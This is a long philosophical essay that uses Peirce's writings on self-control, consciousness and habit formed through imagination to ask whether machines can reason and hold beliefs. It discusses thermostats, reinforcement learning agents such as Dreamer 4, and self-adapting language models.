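This reading is compatible with the one that stresses theorematic reasoning, because this one concerns whether a conclusion follows and the other concerns how anyone finds it. Some people infer from logical machines that reasoning is nothing more than mechanism, while Peirce inferred that logic does not depend on minds. Amini concludes that the existence of these machines cannot settle which inference is right. It follows that a machine's correct answers are not enough to show that it believes them, and that its lack of a soul, if it lacks one, is no objection to its logic.

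### The thermometer that runs the heating

In 1907 Peirce considered a simpler machine, a thermometer connected to heating and cooling equipment so that the equipment responds whenever the temperature gets too high or too low. We would now call this a thermostat. Peirce remarked that in ordinary speech we call what it does automatic regulation, which we think of as the opposite of the action of a sign.

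A woman who reads the same thermometer and opens a window takes the height of the mercury as a sign of how warm the room is. This involves three things: the sign, the temperature it stands for and the interpretant, which here is the sign's effect on her. Legris and Olezza argue that the thermostat involves only a cause and its effect. Peirce allowed that the thermometer might be a "quasi-sign", something that resembles a sign but falls short of being one, and Legris and Olezza extend this description to logical machines and computers.

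The passage supports this less strongly than it may seem to. Peirce was reporting how people ordinarily talk, and his example was a thermostat, which responds to 15 degrees the same way every time. He held that the final effect of a concept is a change of habit, and a thermostat's habits don't change. Training does change a neural network's habits. Fetzer proposed another test, that a system uses signs if it can make mistakes, because making a mistake means taking something for what it is not. As Legris and Olezza point out, networks misclassify photographs, so either the test is wrong or networks pass it. Legris and Olezza conclude that modern AI meets one of Peirce's two conditions for the full action of signs, learning, but not the other, spontaneity.

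Nöth (2008), in *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, asks to what degree a machine uses signs and rejects a yes-or-no answer. He draws on Peirce's synechism, the doctrine that nature is continuous and has no sharp boundary between mind and matter. A computer that recognises two characters as the same already uses signs in a simple way, but these signs refer only to its own input and internal states. It has no previous acquaintance with the things that words denote. Nöth also holds that computers lack purposes of their own, which is a separate question from whether they can interpret anything.

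### Solving a problem and choosing one

Peirce grouped several abilities under "originality", including finding the steps of von Staudt's proof and deciding that the theorem is worth proving. A machine might have the first without the second.

Suppose mathematicians give a language model a statement they have tried for decades to prove. The model returns a proof that depends on a construction none of them had thought of, and they confirm that the proof is correct.

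Such a proof would be hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot reason theorematically, because the statement did not contain the construction, just as the pentagon did not contain its diagonals. A defender of the claim could reply that an idea counts as theorematic only if it comes from a living choice. But then we could no longer tell from a proof whether the reasoning behind it was theorematic, so we could not use the word to distinguish kinds of proof, as Peirce did.

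An older objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Babbage's engine could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Legris and Olezza cite Turing's 1950 reply that this need not be true of machines that learn. They grant that DALL-E, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written descriptions, produces original images. But they call this at best half of creativity, or an artificial kind of it, partly because nothing in the system corresponds to human motivation. Motivation, though, affects which problem someone takes up more than whether they can solve it.

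The model in the imagined case did not choose its problem, which the mathematicians had posed long before, so its success would not show that it had the initiative Peirce denied to machines. Failure would not show that it lacked initiative either, since a person with many projects of her own can fail at a task that someone else sets her. To test for initiative, one would have to leave a system without a set question and see whether it took one up, kept at it, and dropped it for a reason. Producing questions would not be enough, because a short program can print unsolved equations all day without any of them being its own problem in a sense Peirce would have cared about.

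In any case, belief probably does not require this kind of initiative. A bookkeeper may spend forty years on accounts that other people give him, never set himself a problem, and still believe that the March figures balance. Peirce's definition of belief requires control over one's habits, which a person can have while working entirely on tasks set by others.

### Going by a rule of thumb

Peirce comes closest to that requirement in *Reasoning and Instinct*. After imagining his machine for arithmetic, he asked whether we ought to call it a reasoning machine. He refused to rule this out merely because the machine was not conscious or reached its results differently than we do. He thought that words such as "reasoning" are valuable instruments and that we should set their limits by what they are useful for.

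He thinks the word is useful for distinguishing reasoning from following a rule of thumb. Many people learn at school to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, but never learn why this works. They go from premise to conclusion as a reasoner does, and usually get the right answer. But the method itself gives them no assurance that it is correct, and if it doesn't fit the case in hand, they go "hopelessly astray". In genuine reasoning, we deliberately approve of our method and remain ready to re-examine and improve it.

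A machine that works on a fixed principle is in the position of the schoolchild, even if it draws every possible conclusion correctly. Peirce held that it would not strictly be a reasoning machine unless its makers had built it to correct any defect in itself. Otherwise, people would have to examine it to be assured that its conclusions were correct. This sense of "reasoning" is stricter than the one that covers yachts, and it ties reasoning to self-control.

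Peirce did not require complete self-criticism, which he thought impossible because the last act of criticism is itself open to criticism. He also found an element of self-criticism in animals. The palm-swifts of Jamaica had always nested in palms until 1857, when one of their favourite trees blew down and they took over the swallows' nests at the Assembly House. Unlike the network in the clerk's office, the swifts changed their habit without anyone retraining them.

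By this standard, it matters who checks the proof in the imagined case of the old theorem. If only the mathematicians check it, they provide the assurance that it is correct, however ingenious the construction. But a model that looks for gaps in its own proof, and changes how it works when it finds one, does at least part of what Peirce required of a reasoner.

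## What does self-control consist in, and must it be conscious?

We need Peirce's account of the whole process of self-control to judge how much of it a model exercises when it checks its own proofs. He described the process most fully in the Lowell Lectures of 1903 and returned to it repeatedly over the next few years.

### From an ideal to a changed habit

In *Ideals of conduct*, a text from those lectures, Peirce starts with the ideals a person already has, most of which date from childhood. Some conduct simply strikes the person as fine. He also wants his ideals to be consistent, and he imagines the results of fully carrying them out and asks whether he would admire them. After reflecting on his ideals, he forms a general intention to live up to them, and usually some rough rules.

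Peirce's example is a man who comes to think that he ought to talk to a certain person in a certain way. The process then runs as follows:

1. *Resolution.* He decides how he will speak when they meet. Peirce compares the resolution to a plan or diagram. So far it is only an idea, and it may have no effect on what he does.
2. *Determination.* He knows that he might take a different tone in the heat of conversation, so he impresses the resolution on himself, much as one memorises a lesson. It becomes what Peirce calls a determination, a real tendency from which someone who knew of it could predict his conduct.
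3. *Act.* During the conversation he thinks about its subject and perhaps never about his resolution, but the determination still influences how he speaks.
4. *Comparison.* Afterwards he recalls what he did and asks whether it matched his resolution. He may go on to ask whether it matched his general intentions, and then his ideals.
5. *Changed habit.* He approves of what he did or reproaches himself for it, and in either case he will tend to do better next time.

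Now and then he also reviews the ideals themselves. Peirce adds that the stages don't all occur every time, because people often have no chance to form a resolution beforehand.

On this account, self-control works on future conduct, not at the moment of action. Peirce made this point in a letter of about 1906, which Stjernfelt (2021) quotes in *Conscious Self-Control as Criterion for Reasoning*. A man who snaps at a colleague cannot take it back, but he can change how he will respond next week. In the same letter, Peirce described this process as turning a logical sequence into a mechanical one, and admitted that nobody knew how it happens.

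Peirce also wrote in 1903 that self-control is purely inhibitory and "originates nothing", which seems to conflict with a process that ends in a new habit. Stjernfelt reconciles the two by distinguishing single steps from the process as a whole. At each step an impulse or an inference turns up by itself, and the person can only keep it or reject it. But many such steps, joined by a purpose, can form a course of training that produces a new habit.

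Some machines control their results but not the habits that produce them. Suppose one program drafts ten answers to a question and a second deletes those with arithmetic mistakes. If tomorrow's drafts contain the same mistakes, no habit has changed. Peirce defined belief as a controlled habit, so filtering results is not enough for a machine to have beliefs.

### Grades of control

In 1905 Peirce described how one kind of control can govern another. Sørensen and Thellefsen quote the passage in *The Normative Sciences, the Sign Universe, Self-control and Rationality* and stress that he did not think his list of kinds of control was complete. The examples in this table are about an imaginary man with a quick temper.

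| Grade of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Inhibitions and coordinations outside consciousness | His muscles keep him upright while he argues |
| Instinctive self-control | He holds back from striking a small child |
| Control that results from training | His parents taught him not to shout at the table |
| Training oneself by a rule | He practises counting to ten before he answers |
| Improving the rule in the light of a principle | Counting makes him look sullen, which is unfair to others, so he asks a question instead |
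| Judging the principle by an ideal of what is fine | He asks whether a life devoted to fairness is one he can admire |

Stjernfelt counts seven grades of self-control because he separates improving the rule from the principle that guides the improvement. Peirce thought that animals have more than one grade, and that people's superiority to animals is due more to their greater number of grades than to their versatility.

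To move from one grade of self-control to the next, a person has to turn something he has been thinking with into something he thinks about. Peirce called this operation hypostatic abstraction. His favourite example comes from a Molière comedy that ridicules the idea that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Peirce defended speaking of such a power because we can then ask further questions about it, such as which ingredient is responsible. In the same way, the man in the table can improve his rule of counting to ten only once he thinks about the rule as well as following it. Stjernfelt suggests that this ability may be what separates people from other animals and from machines.

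### Why reasoning is a kind of conduct

Peirce applied the same description to thought. Suppose a woman sees a wet pavement and thinks that it has rained. She cannot resist the thought at the instant it occurs, and Peirce says this is true of every inference. But she can then compare it with a general pattern and ask whether conclusions of this kind are sound. If she remembers that a lorry washes the street on Tuesdays, she drops the conclusion. If she approves of it, it will withstand later doubts much better.

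Her inference corresponds to the act in moral conduct, and the pattern to a moral rule. Peirce thought the two cases differ in one way. People often fail to take a moral lesson to heart, whereas an inference that self-criticism rejects disappears at once, because it is not hard to give up. This is too optimistic, since rejecting an inference once does not remove the habit that produced it. Many gamblers accept that coin tosses are independent and still expect heads after a run of tails.

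In Peirce's strict sense, someone who reasons also thinks that similar reasoning would be right in every similar case. If the idea of rain merely came into the woman's head and she could not help believing it, she would not have reasoned. In the *Adirondack Summer School Lectures* (1905), Peirce said that only this deliberate control distinguishes reasoning from forming a belief through the association of ideas.

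Peirce had argued for the restriction in 1902, in a text that Sørensen and Thellefsen quote. Logic is mainly the criticism of reasoning as good or bad. It is pointless to criticise an operation that is beyond all control, correction or improvement. So reasoning must be something we can control.

This argument does not show that reasoners must control themselves, because criticism can be useful even when the thing criticized cannot correct itself. When a pocket calculator rounds numbers wrongly, for example, the manufacturer can correct the fault. The argument needs the stronger premise that criticism of reasoning is directed at the reasoner, who can act on it. This is plausible for the woman on the pavement, since we would tell her, not her teachers, that she had forgotten about the lorry.

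Peirce did not expect people to check every inference. In notes on Hume from 1905, which Stjernfelt quotes, he wrote that it is enough for the mind to be able to appeal to a check. He compared this with lawful action, which requires only that the person is confident a court would uphold him, not that a court has tried the case. Since all inferences arrive irresistibly, an inference that nobody could have withheld is therefore one that the thinker would go on accepting whatever a review of it revealed.

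### Three heating controllers

Suppose that a woman wants her living room at 20 degrees. Her radiators stay hot for a while after the boiler stops, so the temperature rises by another 2 degrees. She could install any of three devices:

- *A thermostat* switches the boiler off at 20 degrees every evening, and every evening the room reaches 22.
- *A self-tuning controller* records how far the temperature overshoots and lowers its switching-off point by half that amount. On the second evening it switches off at 19 and the room reaches 21. On the third it switches off at 18.5 and the room reaches 20.5. If *s* is the switching-off point and *p* the peak temperature, the new switching-off point is *s* − ½(*p* − 20), and the overshoot halves each time.
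- *A rule-revising controller* starts with the same rule but also records how well the rule works. In spring the sun warms the room, so the temperature rises by 4 degrees after switching off on sunny days and still by 2 on cloudy ones. If sunny and cloudy days alternate, the halving rule always corrects for yesterday's weather. It settles into missing by about 1.3 degrees, too warm on sunny days and too cold on cloudy ones. The device tests other rules on its records, finds that using the average rise would miss by only 1 degree, and switches to that rule.

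The thermostat, like the one Peirce discussed in 1907, compares the room's temperature with a setting but never compares its own performance with anything. The self-tuning controller begins to fit his description of self-control, because it acts, compares the result with a standard and changes how it will act next time. In his grades of self-control, it trains itself by a rule, and Peirce allowed that the rule at this grade may be "special and irrational". The rule-revising controller does something like the next grade, because it improves the rule by which it trains itself. It also has a crude counterpart of hypostatic abstraction, since its rule is stored in memory as something that another part of the program can examine and replace.

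Neither controller can question the aim of 20 degrees. If the woman goes away for a month, both will keep heating the empty room to that temperature. A person in charge of the boiler would ask what the heating was for. The rule-revising controller is also limited to the kinds of rule its engineer allowed for, whereas a person can examine almost anything he relies on.

An engineer could object that even the rule-revising controller is one fixed program that computes a switching-off point from a long record of temperatures. On that description, the way it works never changes, and the levels are only a way of talking about it. But if the laws of nature fix how a man's brain responds to everything that has happened to him, he can be described the same way. Peirce was willing to grant determinists all they asked, and held that the man would still be free because he could make his life more reasonable.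 The levels also differ in the mistakes they can correct. A thermostat can correct a cold room, the self-tuning controller a bad setting, and the rule-revising controller a bad way of choosing settings.

Peirce discussed a mechanical version of this in a 1910 manuscript that Stjernfelt quotes. A governor stops a steam engine from running too fast, and a second governor can stop the first from acting too strongly. Peirce thought that each addition complicated the machine so much that engineers would hardly consider going further. In people, he thought, only lack of time limits how far self-government can go. Stjernfelt finds this argument weak because it depends on how far engineering has advanced. Software has weakened it further, since it can add another level of control without adding moving parts.

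In the letter of about 1906, Peirce described a man as "a machine with automatic controls, one over another", with at least five or six grades of these controls, and doubted that people have any more freedom than that. If so, people are machines too, and the heating controllers fall short of us in how many controls they have and how much these cover.

### What controls the controller?

Suppose a habit is under control only if something else controls it, and that this controller needs a controller of its own. Then controlling any habit would require infinitely many controllers. But if the series stops, control of the habit depends on a controller that nothing controls.

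Peirce thought complete self-criticism impossible and denied that anyone completes an endless series of controls. In *Perceptual Judgments and Generality*, from his Harvard lectures of 1903, he considers someone who judges that event C came after event A. She may have inferred this from noticing that C came after B, and B after A. But those are also judgments about the order of events. If she had inferred every such judgment from earlier ones, she would have had to perform an infinite series of acts of criticism, each with its own effort. Achilles can pass through infinitely many points on his way to the tortoise because he does not need a separate effort for each. She must therefore have made at least one judgment about the order of events without inferring it from anything.

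Peirce called this kind of judgment, which we can neither control nor criticise, a perceptual judgment. In *The Three Cotary Propositions* he made it the first premise of all controlled thinking. Poggiani explains that Peirce also recognised general beliefs that rest on no criticism, such as the belief that fire burns flesh or that memory is on the whole trustworthy. He also recognised "acritical" inferences, in which a person knows that one belief has led to another but is not aware of any general principle behind the step. Control therefore depends on habits that we do not control.

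This stops the regress, but some of these habits may still be bad, and Peirce did not claim that they were infallible. Poggiani cites his warning that a small piece of information may suddenly let us imagine what no effort of thought could before. For example, it seems undeniable that a whole is greater than any of its parts, until someone points out that every whole number has its own double, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, although the even numbers are only a part. We can therefore come to criticise a belief that had served as a foundation, provided that other beliefs remain in place while we do so.

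The reply also weakens the common objection that machines cannot control themselves because their programmers chose their final standards. People do not begin by choosing theirs either. In *Peirce's pragmatist portrait of deliberative rationality*, Colapietro (2017) describes how adults say "No" to an infant's impulses long before the child can restrain them, and how the child gradually learns to say it to itself. He notes that if a self comes into being through self-control, it seems that a self must already exist to do the controlling. His account of infancy suggests that the first controls belong to other people and the child takes them over piece by piece.

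Where a standard came from therefore matters less than whether its holder could ever question it. At any given moment, at least one standard in use goes unchecked. For a person, the unchecked standard can change. A manager who judges her conduct by loyalty to her firm may ask next year whether the firm deserves it. For the rule-revising controller, the unchecked standard is always 20 degrees. To avoid this, a machine would need a single method of review, rather than an infinite stack of controllers, that it could apply to anything it relied on, including its earlier reviews, for as long as it had time.

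### Must the control be conscious?

Stjernfelt reads Peirce's work from about 1902 as requiring conscious control. His main support comes from *Normative Judgments*, another part of the Harvard lectures. Peirce says there that some operations of the mind are exactly like inferences except that they are unconscious, therefore uncontrollable, and therefore not open to criticism. The argument runs:

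1. Reasoning is open to criticism that the reasoner can act on.
2. A reasoner can act on such criticism only if he can control the inference.
3. Nobody can control an inference of which he is unconscious.
4. So reasoning is conscious.

Stjernfelt concludes that automata may produce true beliefs but not justified ones, though he does not mean that we should distrust them. In 1893 Peirce compared the countless small inferences of daily life with breathing and digestion, which go better without interference from reason. But in unfamiliar cases, Stjernfelt holds, a conscious self has to scrutinise each result. His conclusion assumes a demanding view of justification. An automaton can have justified beliefs if they need only come from a method that usually yields the truth. But most automata have none if the believer must also be able to vouch for the method, which Peirce thought someone who merely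 follows a rule of thumb cannot do.

The third step is the weakest. It is plausible about people, since a man who doesn't know that he interrupts his colleagues can hardly try to stop. But he may be unable to stop only because the information never reaches whatever in him reviews and changes his habits. The self-tuning controller corrects its overshoot because a record of it reaches the part that adjusts the setting, and few people would think the device is conscious. Peirce's own list of grades begins with inhibitions that "entirely escape consciousness". Stjernfelt can answer that Peirce reserved the term "self-controlled" for control by the thinker's self, which excludes the muscles that keep a man upright and probably the heating controller. But Stjernfelt would then have to show that nothing could have the required kind of self without being conscious.

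Sørensen and Thellefsen hold that the grades of control correspond to grades of consciousness. This may well be true of people. In the passage itself, however, Peirce grades control by the standard that guides it, placing a principle above an arbitrary rule, and does not mention any increase in awareness.

Peirce also used the word "consciousness" for three things, which Stjernfelt distinguishes: feeling, which fills a single moment; the sense of something that resists us; and a synthetic consciousness that binds time together, as when we follow a melody or a proof. Reasoning belongs to the third kind. In 1902 Peirce wrote that the feeling of the passing instant "has, as such, no room for rationality". In a 1905 passage that Poggiani quotes, he said that reasoning must be conscious, but that this consciousness is ultimately a "sense of taking a habit".

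We can describe much of synthetic consciousness by what it does. It holds the premises, the conclusion and the rule together so that the thinker can compare them, and this description doesn't obviously rule out a machine. But Stjernfelt points out that for Peirce the three kinds of consciousness always occur together, so nothing is conscious without feeling. On that view, a machine that made all the right comparisons but felt nothing would not be conscious.

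Peirce's remarks on feeling suggest that self-control may not depend on it. A man feels satisfied when he judges that his conduct matched his resolution, but Peirce compares this feeling to the colour of the ink in a printed sentence, which makes no difference to what the sentence means. He also imagines a man in whom "the very nerve of pleasure" has been cut. This man would feel neither pleasure nor pain but would still do what he was determined to do.

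Colapietro, by contrast, can hardly imagine self-control without feelings of self-reproach. Peirce's example partly supports him, because Peirce added that the man's intentions would become more inflexible. Someone who is never hurt by failure may carry out his plans well but be slow to change them, and changing them is the part of self-control that matters most for belief. However, the judgment "I failed" might prompt such changes without the hurt, as the recorded overshoot does in the heating controller.

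In 1907, as Stjernfelt reports, Peirce wrote that consciousness has a real function in self-control, because without it, "or at least without that of which it is symptomatic", our inner resolves could not affect our outward habits. If consciousness is a symptom of the process that does the controlling, that process might sometimes occur without consciousness. Peirce did not say whether it could, and Stjernfelt grants that he never settled exactly what consciousness contributes.

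Poggiani starts from a different remark of 1905. Peirce called the awareness of taking a habit a "peculiar nucleolus", or tiny kernel, and said that the secret of rational consciousness is to be found less by studying this kernel than by reviewing the whole process of self-control. For Poggiani, that process includes the uncriticised beliefs from which inquiry starts and the settled beliefs to which it returns. He argues that the soundness of an inference does not depend on how much control the thinker has over it. Augustine reasoned that if he was mistaken, he must exist. Peirce classed this inference as acritical, yet it is as sound as any drawn with a principle in mind. Poggiani concludes that uncriticised beliefs are genuine beliefs, because the aim of belief is stability and these beliefs are stable.

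Stability alone would be too low a standard for belief, since a stone's tendency to fall is more stable than any opinion. Poggiani's account avoids this problem because it concerns stability that doubt can upset and inquiry can restore. To have beliefs, a machine would therefore need to be capable of something like doubt and inquiry. Poggiani's argument does not show that inquiry could be wholly unconscious, and he accepts Peirce's statement that reasoning must be conscious. He and Stjernfelt disagree less than they seem to, because Stjernfelt is asking what counts as reasoning, while Poggiani is asking what counts as belief. Whether a believer must be conscious at all is a separate question.

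In a manuscript of 1906, Peirce criticised those who were confident that reasoning requires human consciousness or something like it. He thought they should ask what the nature of reasoning allows, not which reasoners happen to exist. Stjernfelt reconciles this with the requirement that self-control be conscious by proposing that any intelligence able to control itself must have *some* type of consciousness, with which it measures its own activity against the standards of logic. But if this consciousness is only the ability to make that comparison and act on it, a machine with that ability meets the requirement. If it is something more, Stjernfelt needs to explain why the comparison would be impossible without it, and the passages he cites do not explain this.

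Even if self-control must be conscious, a thinker does not need to know how its thoughts come about. Peirce compared the mind to a lawyer who has drawn up a deed. The person who signs it need not know which books the lawyer consulted, provided she knows what the deed binds her to do. By the same argument, a person can reason without knowing anything about her brain cells, and a network's lack of access to its own weights would not by itself disqualify it. But the network would have to be able to tell what it had concluded, from what premises, and by what kind of inference, and to give up the conclusion if the inference proved unsound.

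## How can imagination form a habit, and can a machine learn that way?

A person who gives up an unsound conclusion still has the habit that produced it. Changing the habit takes practice, but some situations, such as a dinner guest catching fire, are too rare or too dangerous to practise in. Peirce thought that people can practise for such situations in imagination, and that the resulting habits govern what they really do.

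### Herbert and the burning dress

In 1907, straight after separating habits from dispositions, Peirce claimed that imagination can form habits, in a passage that Hookway quotes. Someone whom circumstances prevent from repeating an act outwardly can repeat it in imagination. He held that these "fancied reiterations" produce habits just as outward repetitions do, provided that direct effort intensifies them. They work especially well if each comes with a peculiar strong effort, usually compared to "issuing a command to one's future self".

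Peirce's example was his younger brother Herbert. Barrena's *Reason and Imagination in Charles S. Peirce* gives the story as Peirce told it in 1907. The family was at table when burning spirit from a chafing dish dropped on a lady's muslin dress and set it alight. Herbert, hardly more than a child, jumped up instantly and did the right thing, with every movement suited to the purpose. When Charles asked him about it afterwards, Herbert said that since Mrs Longfellow's death he had often gone over in imagination what one ought to do in such an emergency. Fanny Longfellow, the poet's wife, had died in 1861 after her dress caught fire.

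*The Habit-Taking Journey of the Self* (Andacht, 2016) compares the 1907 story with a different version Peirce told in 1902. In the earlier version, the spirits fell on Peirce's mother's skirt, Herbert smothered the fire with a rug, and he explained that he had considered "on a previous day" what he would do. This describes thinking about it on one day, without repetition, so only the 1907 version supports the claim that repetition in imagination forms habits. Peirce's memory of the date is also doubtful, because he recalled being a boy at the time but was 21 when Mrs Longfellow died.

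In the 1902 version, Peirce also says that Herbert grew up to be a prompt sort of person, which suggests a rival explanation. A boy who was quick by temperament might have grabbed the rug without any rehearsal. One would have to compare people who rehearse with similar people who don't to know whether rehearsal made the difference. Psychologists have since made many such comparisons, mostly for sports and manual skills, and have found that mental practice generally helps, though less than physical practice.

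### What a rehearsal needs

In 1902 Peirce described how such a rehearsal goes, in a passage that Barrena summarises. We imagine the stimulus and think out what various responses would lead to. One of them seems particularly satisfactory, and we give it "a deliberate stamp of approval". For Herbert, this comes to four conditions:

1. He imagined a situation that was not present, a dress on fire.
2. He tried out a response in it, such as throwing a rug over the flames.
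3. He judged the result.
4. His readiness to act changed, and the change lasted until there was a real fire.

The first condition requires more than a mental picture. Barrena points out that, for Peirce, an imagined object has some power to stay as it is and resist change. If Herbert had imagined flames that went out whenever he wanted, he would have learned nothing about using a rug to put out a fire.

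Peirce returned to the fourth condition in a 1909 manuscript quoted in *Fashioning Episodes through Virtual Habit* (West, 2018). He wrote that hell is paved with good resolutions, so a resolve has to be baked into a person's "habit machinery" before it can govern what he does. He called the result a "virtual habit", meaning something that has all the effects of a habit without being one. In 1907 he had simply called it a habit, and by his own maxim the change of name makes little difference.

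Peirce was less consistent about the role of effort. In an 1893 text that Barrena cites, mere day-dreams form habits, so that in a similar real situation we behave as we dreamed of behaving. In 1907 he required effort as well, and in a sentence Andacht quotes from that year, he even wrote that inward efforts, not muscular action, produce the habit. By 1909 he was comparing the process to self-hypnosis. In his account, we picture the stimulus and our response as vividly as we can, and seem to order ourselves to act "Thus! Thus!! Thus!!!" Most of these remarks fit the reading that effort makes a rehearsal more effective, though an idle one may also have some effect.

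Imagination also helped Peirce distinguish beliefs from other habits. In 1902 he considered a man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first. When this man imagines getting dressed, he will probably not think of the left leg going first. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines a fire bursting out beside him, he will also imagine himself jumping back. A belief guides imagined conduct as well as real conduct. Peirce also held that a belief-habit formed in imagination will affect what we do if the imagined circumstances come about.

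### Two rehearsals in numbers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. In a very simple version, the program stores a value *Q* for each action, which estimates how good that action is. After each trial it adjusts the value:

*Q ← Q + α(r − Q)*

Here *r* is the reward, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one trial changes the estimate. Suppose a program always picks the action with the highest value. In a fire, it can either "freeze", which has a value of 0.2, or "smother the flames", which has a value of 0. The program simulates a fire in which it smothers the flames, and the simulation returns a reward of 1. With *α* at 0.5, the values change as follows.

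| | "Smother the flames" | "Freeze" | What the program would do in a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rehearsal | 0 | 0.2 | freeze |
| After one rehearsal | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 | 0.2 | smother the flames |
| After two rehearsals | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.2 | smother the flames |

The program has performed no outward act, yet it would now behave differently in a real fire. The formula works the same way whether *r* comes from the world or from a simulation. This matches Peirce's claim that inner repetitions form habits "just as do" outer ones. A bad simulation can therefore produce a bad habit. If the simulated rug always works but the real one is too thin, the first real failure lowers 0.75 to 0.375. A second lowers it to about 0.19, and the program goes back to freezing.

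### From Dyna to Dreamer

The computer scientist Richard Sutton built rehearsal of this kind into a program called Dyna around 1990. After each real move, Dyna updates the value of that move and records what followed it. It then picks some earlier situations and actions from its records, looks up what followed, and repeats the update as if it had just made those moves. In a maze, it can keep improving its choices for distant corridors while standing still.

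The simplest form of Dyna can rehearse only events it has already encountered. Herbert had never fought a fire, only heard about one. To rehearse an event it has not encountered, as he did, a machine needs a model that can predict what would happen in new cases.

The Dreamer programs use a neural network for this, called a world model, which learns to predict what will follow from an action. The third Dreamer appeared in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025. Its best-known test was Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks. The network predicted the next 45 steps of the game from five frames and a list of actions, without seeing any more images. Every Dreamer agent found at least one diamond during training, and none of the rival programs found any. Even by the end, though, the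 Dreamer agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. They also practised in the game itself for 100 million steps, so their success doesn't show how much imagination contributed.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took the outward practice away. Their agent, Dreamer 4, never touched the game while it was learning. Its training had three phases:

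1. *Learning how the world behaves.* The network learned to predict the game from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.
2. *Copying people.* It learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards. The researchers had used the game's event records to mark where players completed any of 20 tasks, such as mining iron.
3. *Practising in imagination.* Starting from a recorded scene, the network generated a continuation of its own, choosing actions and predicting what each would lead to. Training strengthened the actions that went better than expected and weakened those that went worse.

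Hafner and colleagues then put the agent into the real game for 1,000 episodes of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

The low diamond figure matters less here than the comparison Hafner and colleagues made with the agent before the third phase, when it had only copied people. Imagined practice raised the agent's success rate and made it faster, and it helped most with the hardest items. Herbert's story lacks this comparison, since nobody knows what he would have done without rehearsing.

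Dreamer 4 also shows why the imagined world has to resist. Hafner and colleagues let people play inside several world models to see whether ordinary actions had their proper effects. Players completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of a rival called Oasis. In Oasis, a player who placed a few blocks would soon see large structures that nobody had built, so an agent that practised there might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall. Dreamer 4's designers tried to avoid a similar fault. They gave the agent extra recordings of successful play to imitate, but did not train the world model's predictions on them, because it would then have predicted success too often. The world model still has flaws, since it keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

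Another of their experiments comes closer to Herbert's position. Minecraft has three regions, and the researchers trained the network on videos from all of them but included the players' key presses for only one. The network could still predict fairly well what the keys would do in the other two, where it had only seen others act. On a scale where 0% is a network trained without key presses and 100% is one trained with all of them, it reached 76% on one measure of picture accuracy and 80% on another.

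### A model that writes its own lessons

Language models can also write their own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A program trains the model on both, which changes its weights, and then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text.

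The model also practices writing such lists. It writes five for each of 50 passages, and the program tries each list on the model separately to see which leads to the best answers. The program then trains the model to write more lists like the best one. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues compared several kinds of training material. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

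| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, before practice at writing lists | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own list, after practice at writing lists | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, which recalls Peirce's low opinion of "slothful repetition". Drawing out consequences helped much more. Part of the gain may come from the extra training text, since Zweiger and colleagues found that longer lists work better.

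SEAL satisfies the fourth condition, because the weights stay changed after the passage is gone. But the change wears off as the model learns from further passages, and its answers about the earlier ones gradually get worse. SEAL satisfies the second condition less well, because the model does not put itself in a situation and try out a response. The researchers compare it to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. This may be enough to form a belief if a belief can be a habit of inference. It may not be enough if a belief has to be a habit of action, because SEAL has so far rehearsed only what to say.

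*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL and describes what the model writes in more general terms. It defines a "self-edit" as a procedure that a computer can run to change a system so that its future version performs better. A self-edit could in principle gather new data or rewrite the software around the model, but this paper and SEAL both restrict it to training material and training settings, which a fixed rule then applies to the weights.

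A self-edit therefore looks much like a command to one's future self. The later model never receives the command, because training has already built its effect into the weights. Herbert likewise need not have recalled his instructions to himself when the dress caught fire. Having given them earlier led him to act without stopping to think.

### Reasoning that leaves nothing behind

Most language models can rehearse in a more familiar way, by reasoning in writing before they answer. Suppose a user asks one what to do if a guest's dress catches fire. The model describes the scene, considers running for help, notes that the flames would spread in the meantime, and decides on smothering them with a rug. It has imagined a situation, tried responses and judged the results. It will probably recommend the rug for the rest of the conversation.

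None of this changes the weights, so the model normally starts its next conversation with no trace of the rehearsal. It may well reach the same answer again, but only because of tendencies it already had. In the numerical example, this would be like working out on paper that "smother the flames" should have a value of 0.75 but leaving the stored value at 0.

Beliefs don't have to last long. A woman may believe for five minutes that the kettle is on, and a conversation with a language model can go on for hours. If the context counts as part of the machine's memory, then reasoning can give the machine a new readiness to act for as long as the text remains, which is a reasonable case for short-lived beliefs. But Peirce was explaining how someone prepares for an occasion that may come months later, after he has thought about many other things, and that kind of preparation requires a change that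 outlasts the text.

The same written reasoning can have a lasting effect during training, if the training program strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model's tendencies then change, as Herbert's did. So its reasoning counts as practice only when a training program is running, and the model normally doesn't control that.

### Who starts, who judges, and what effort would be

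Herbert heard about a death and kept returning to it in his mind without being told to. Dreamer 4 practised because its engineers had scheduled a third phase, using scenes from recordings they had chosen. SEAL's researchers supplied the passages. An engineer could reduce this difference by making a program rehearse whenever events turn out very differently from its predictions, much as the news from the Longfellows' house set Herbert thinking. The program would then start its own rehearsals, although the engineer would still have chosen what triggers them.

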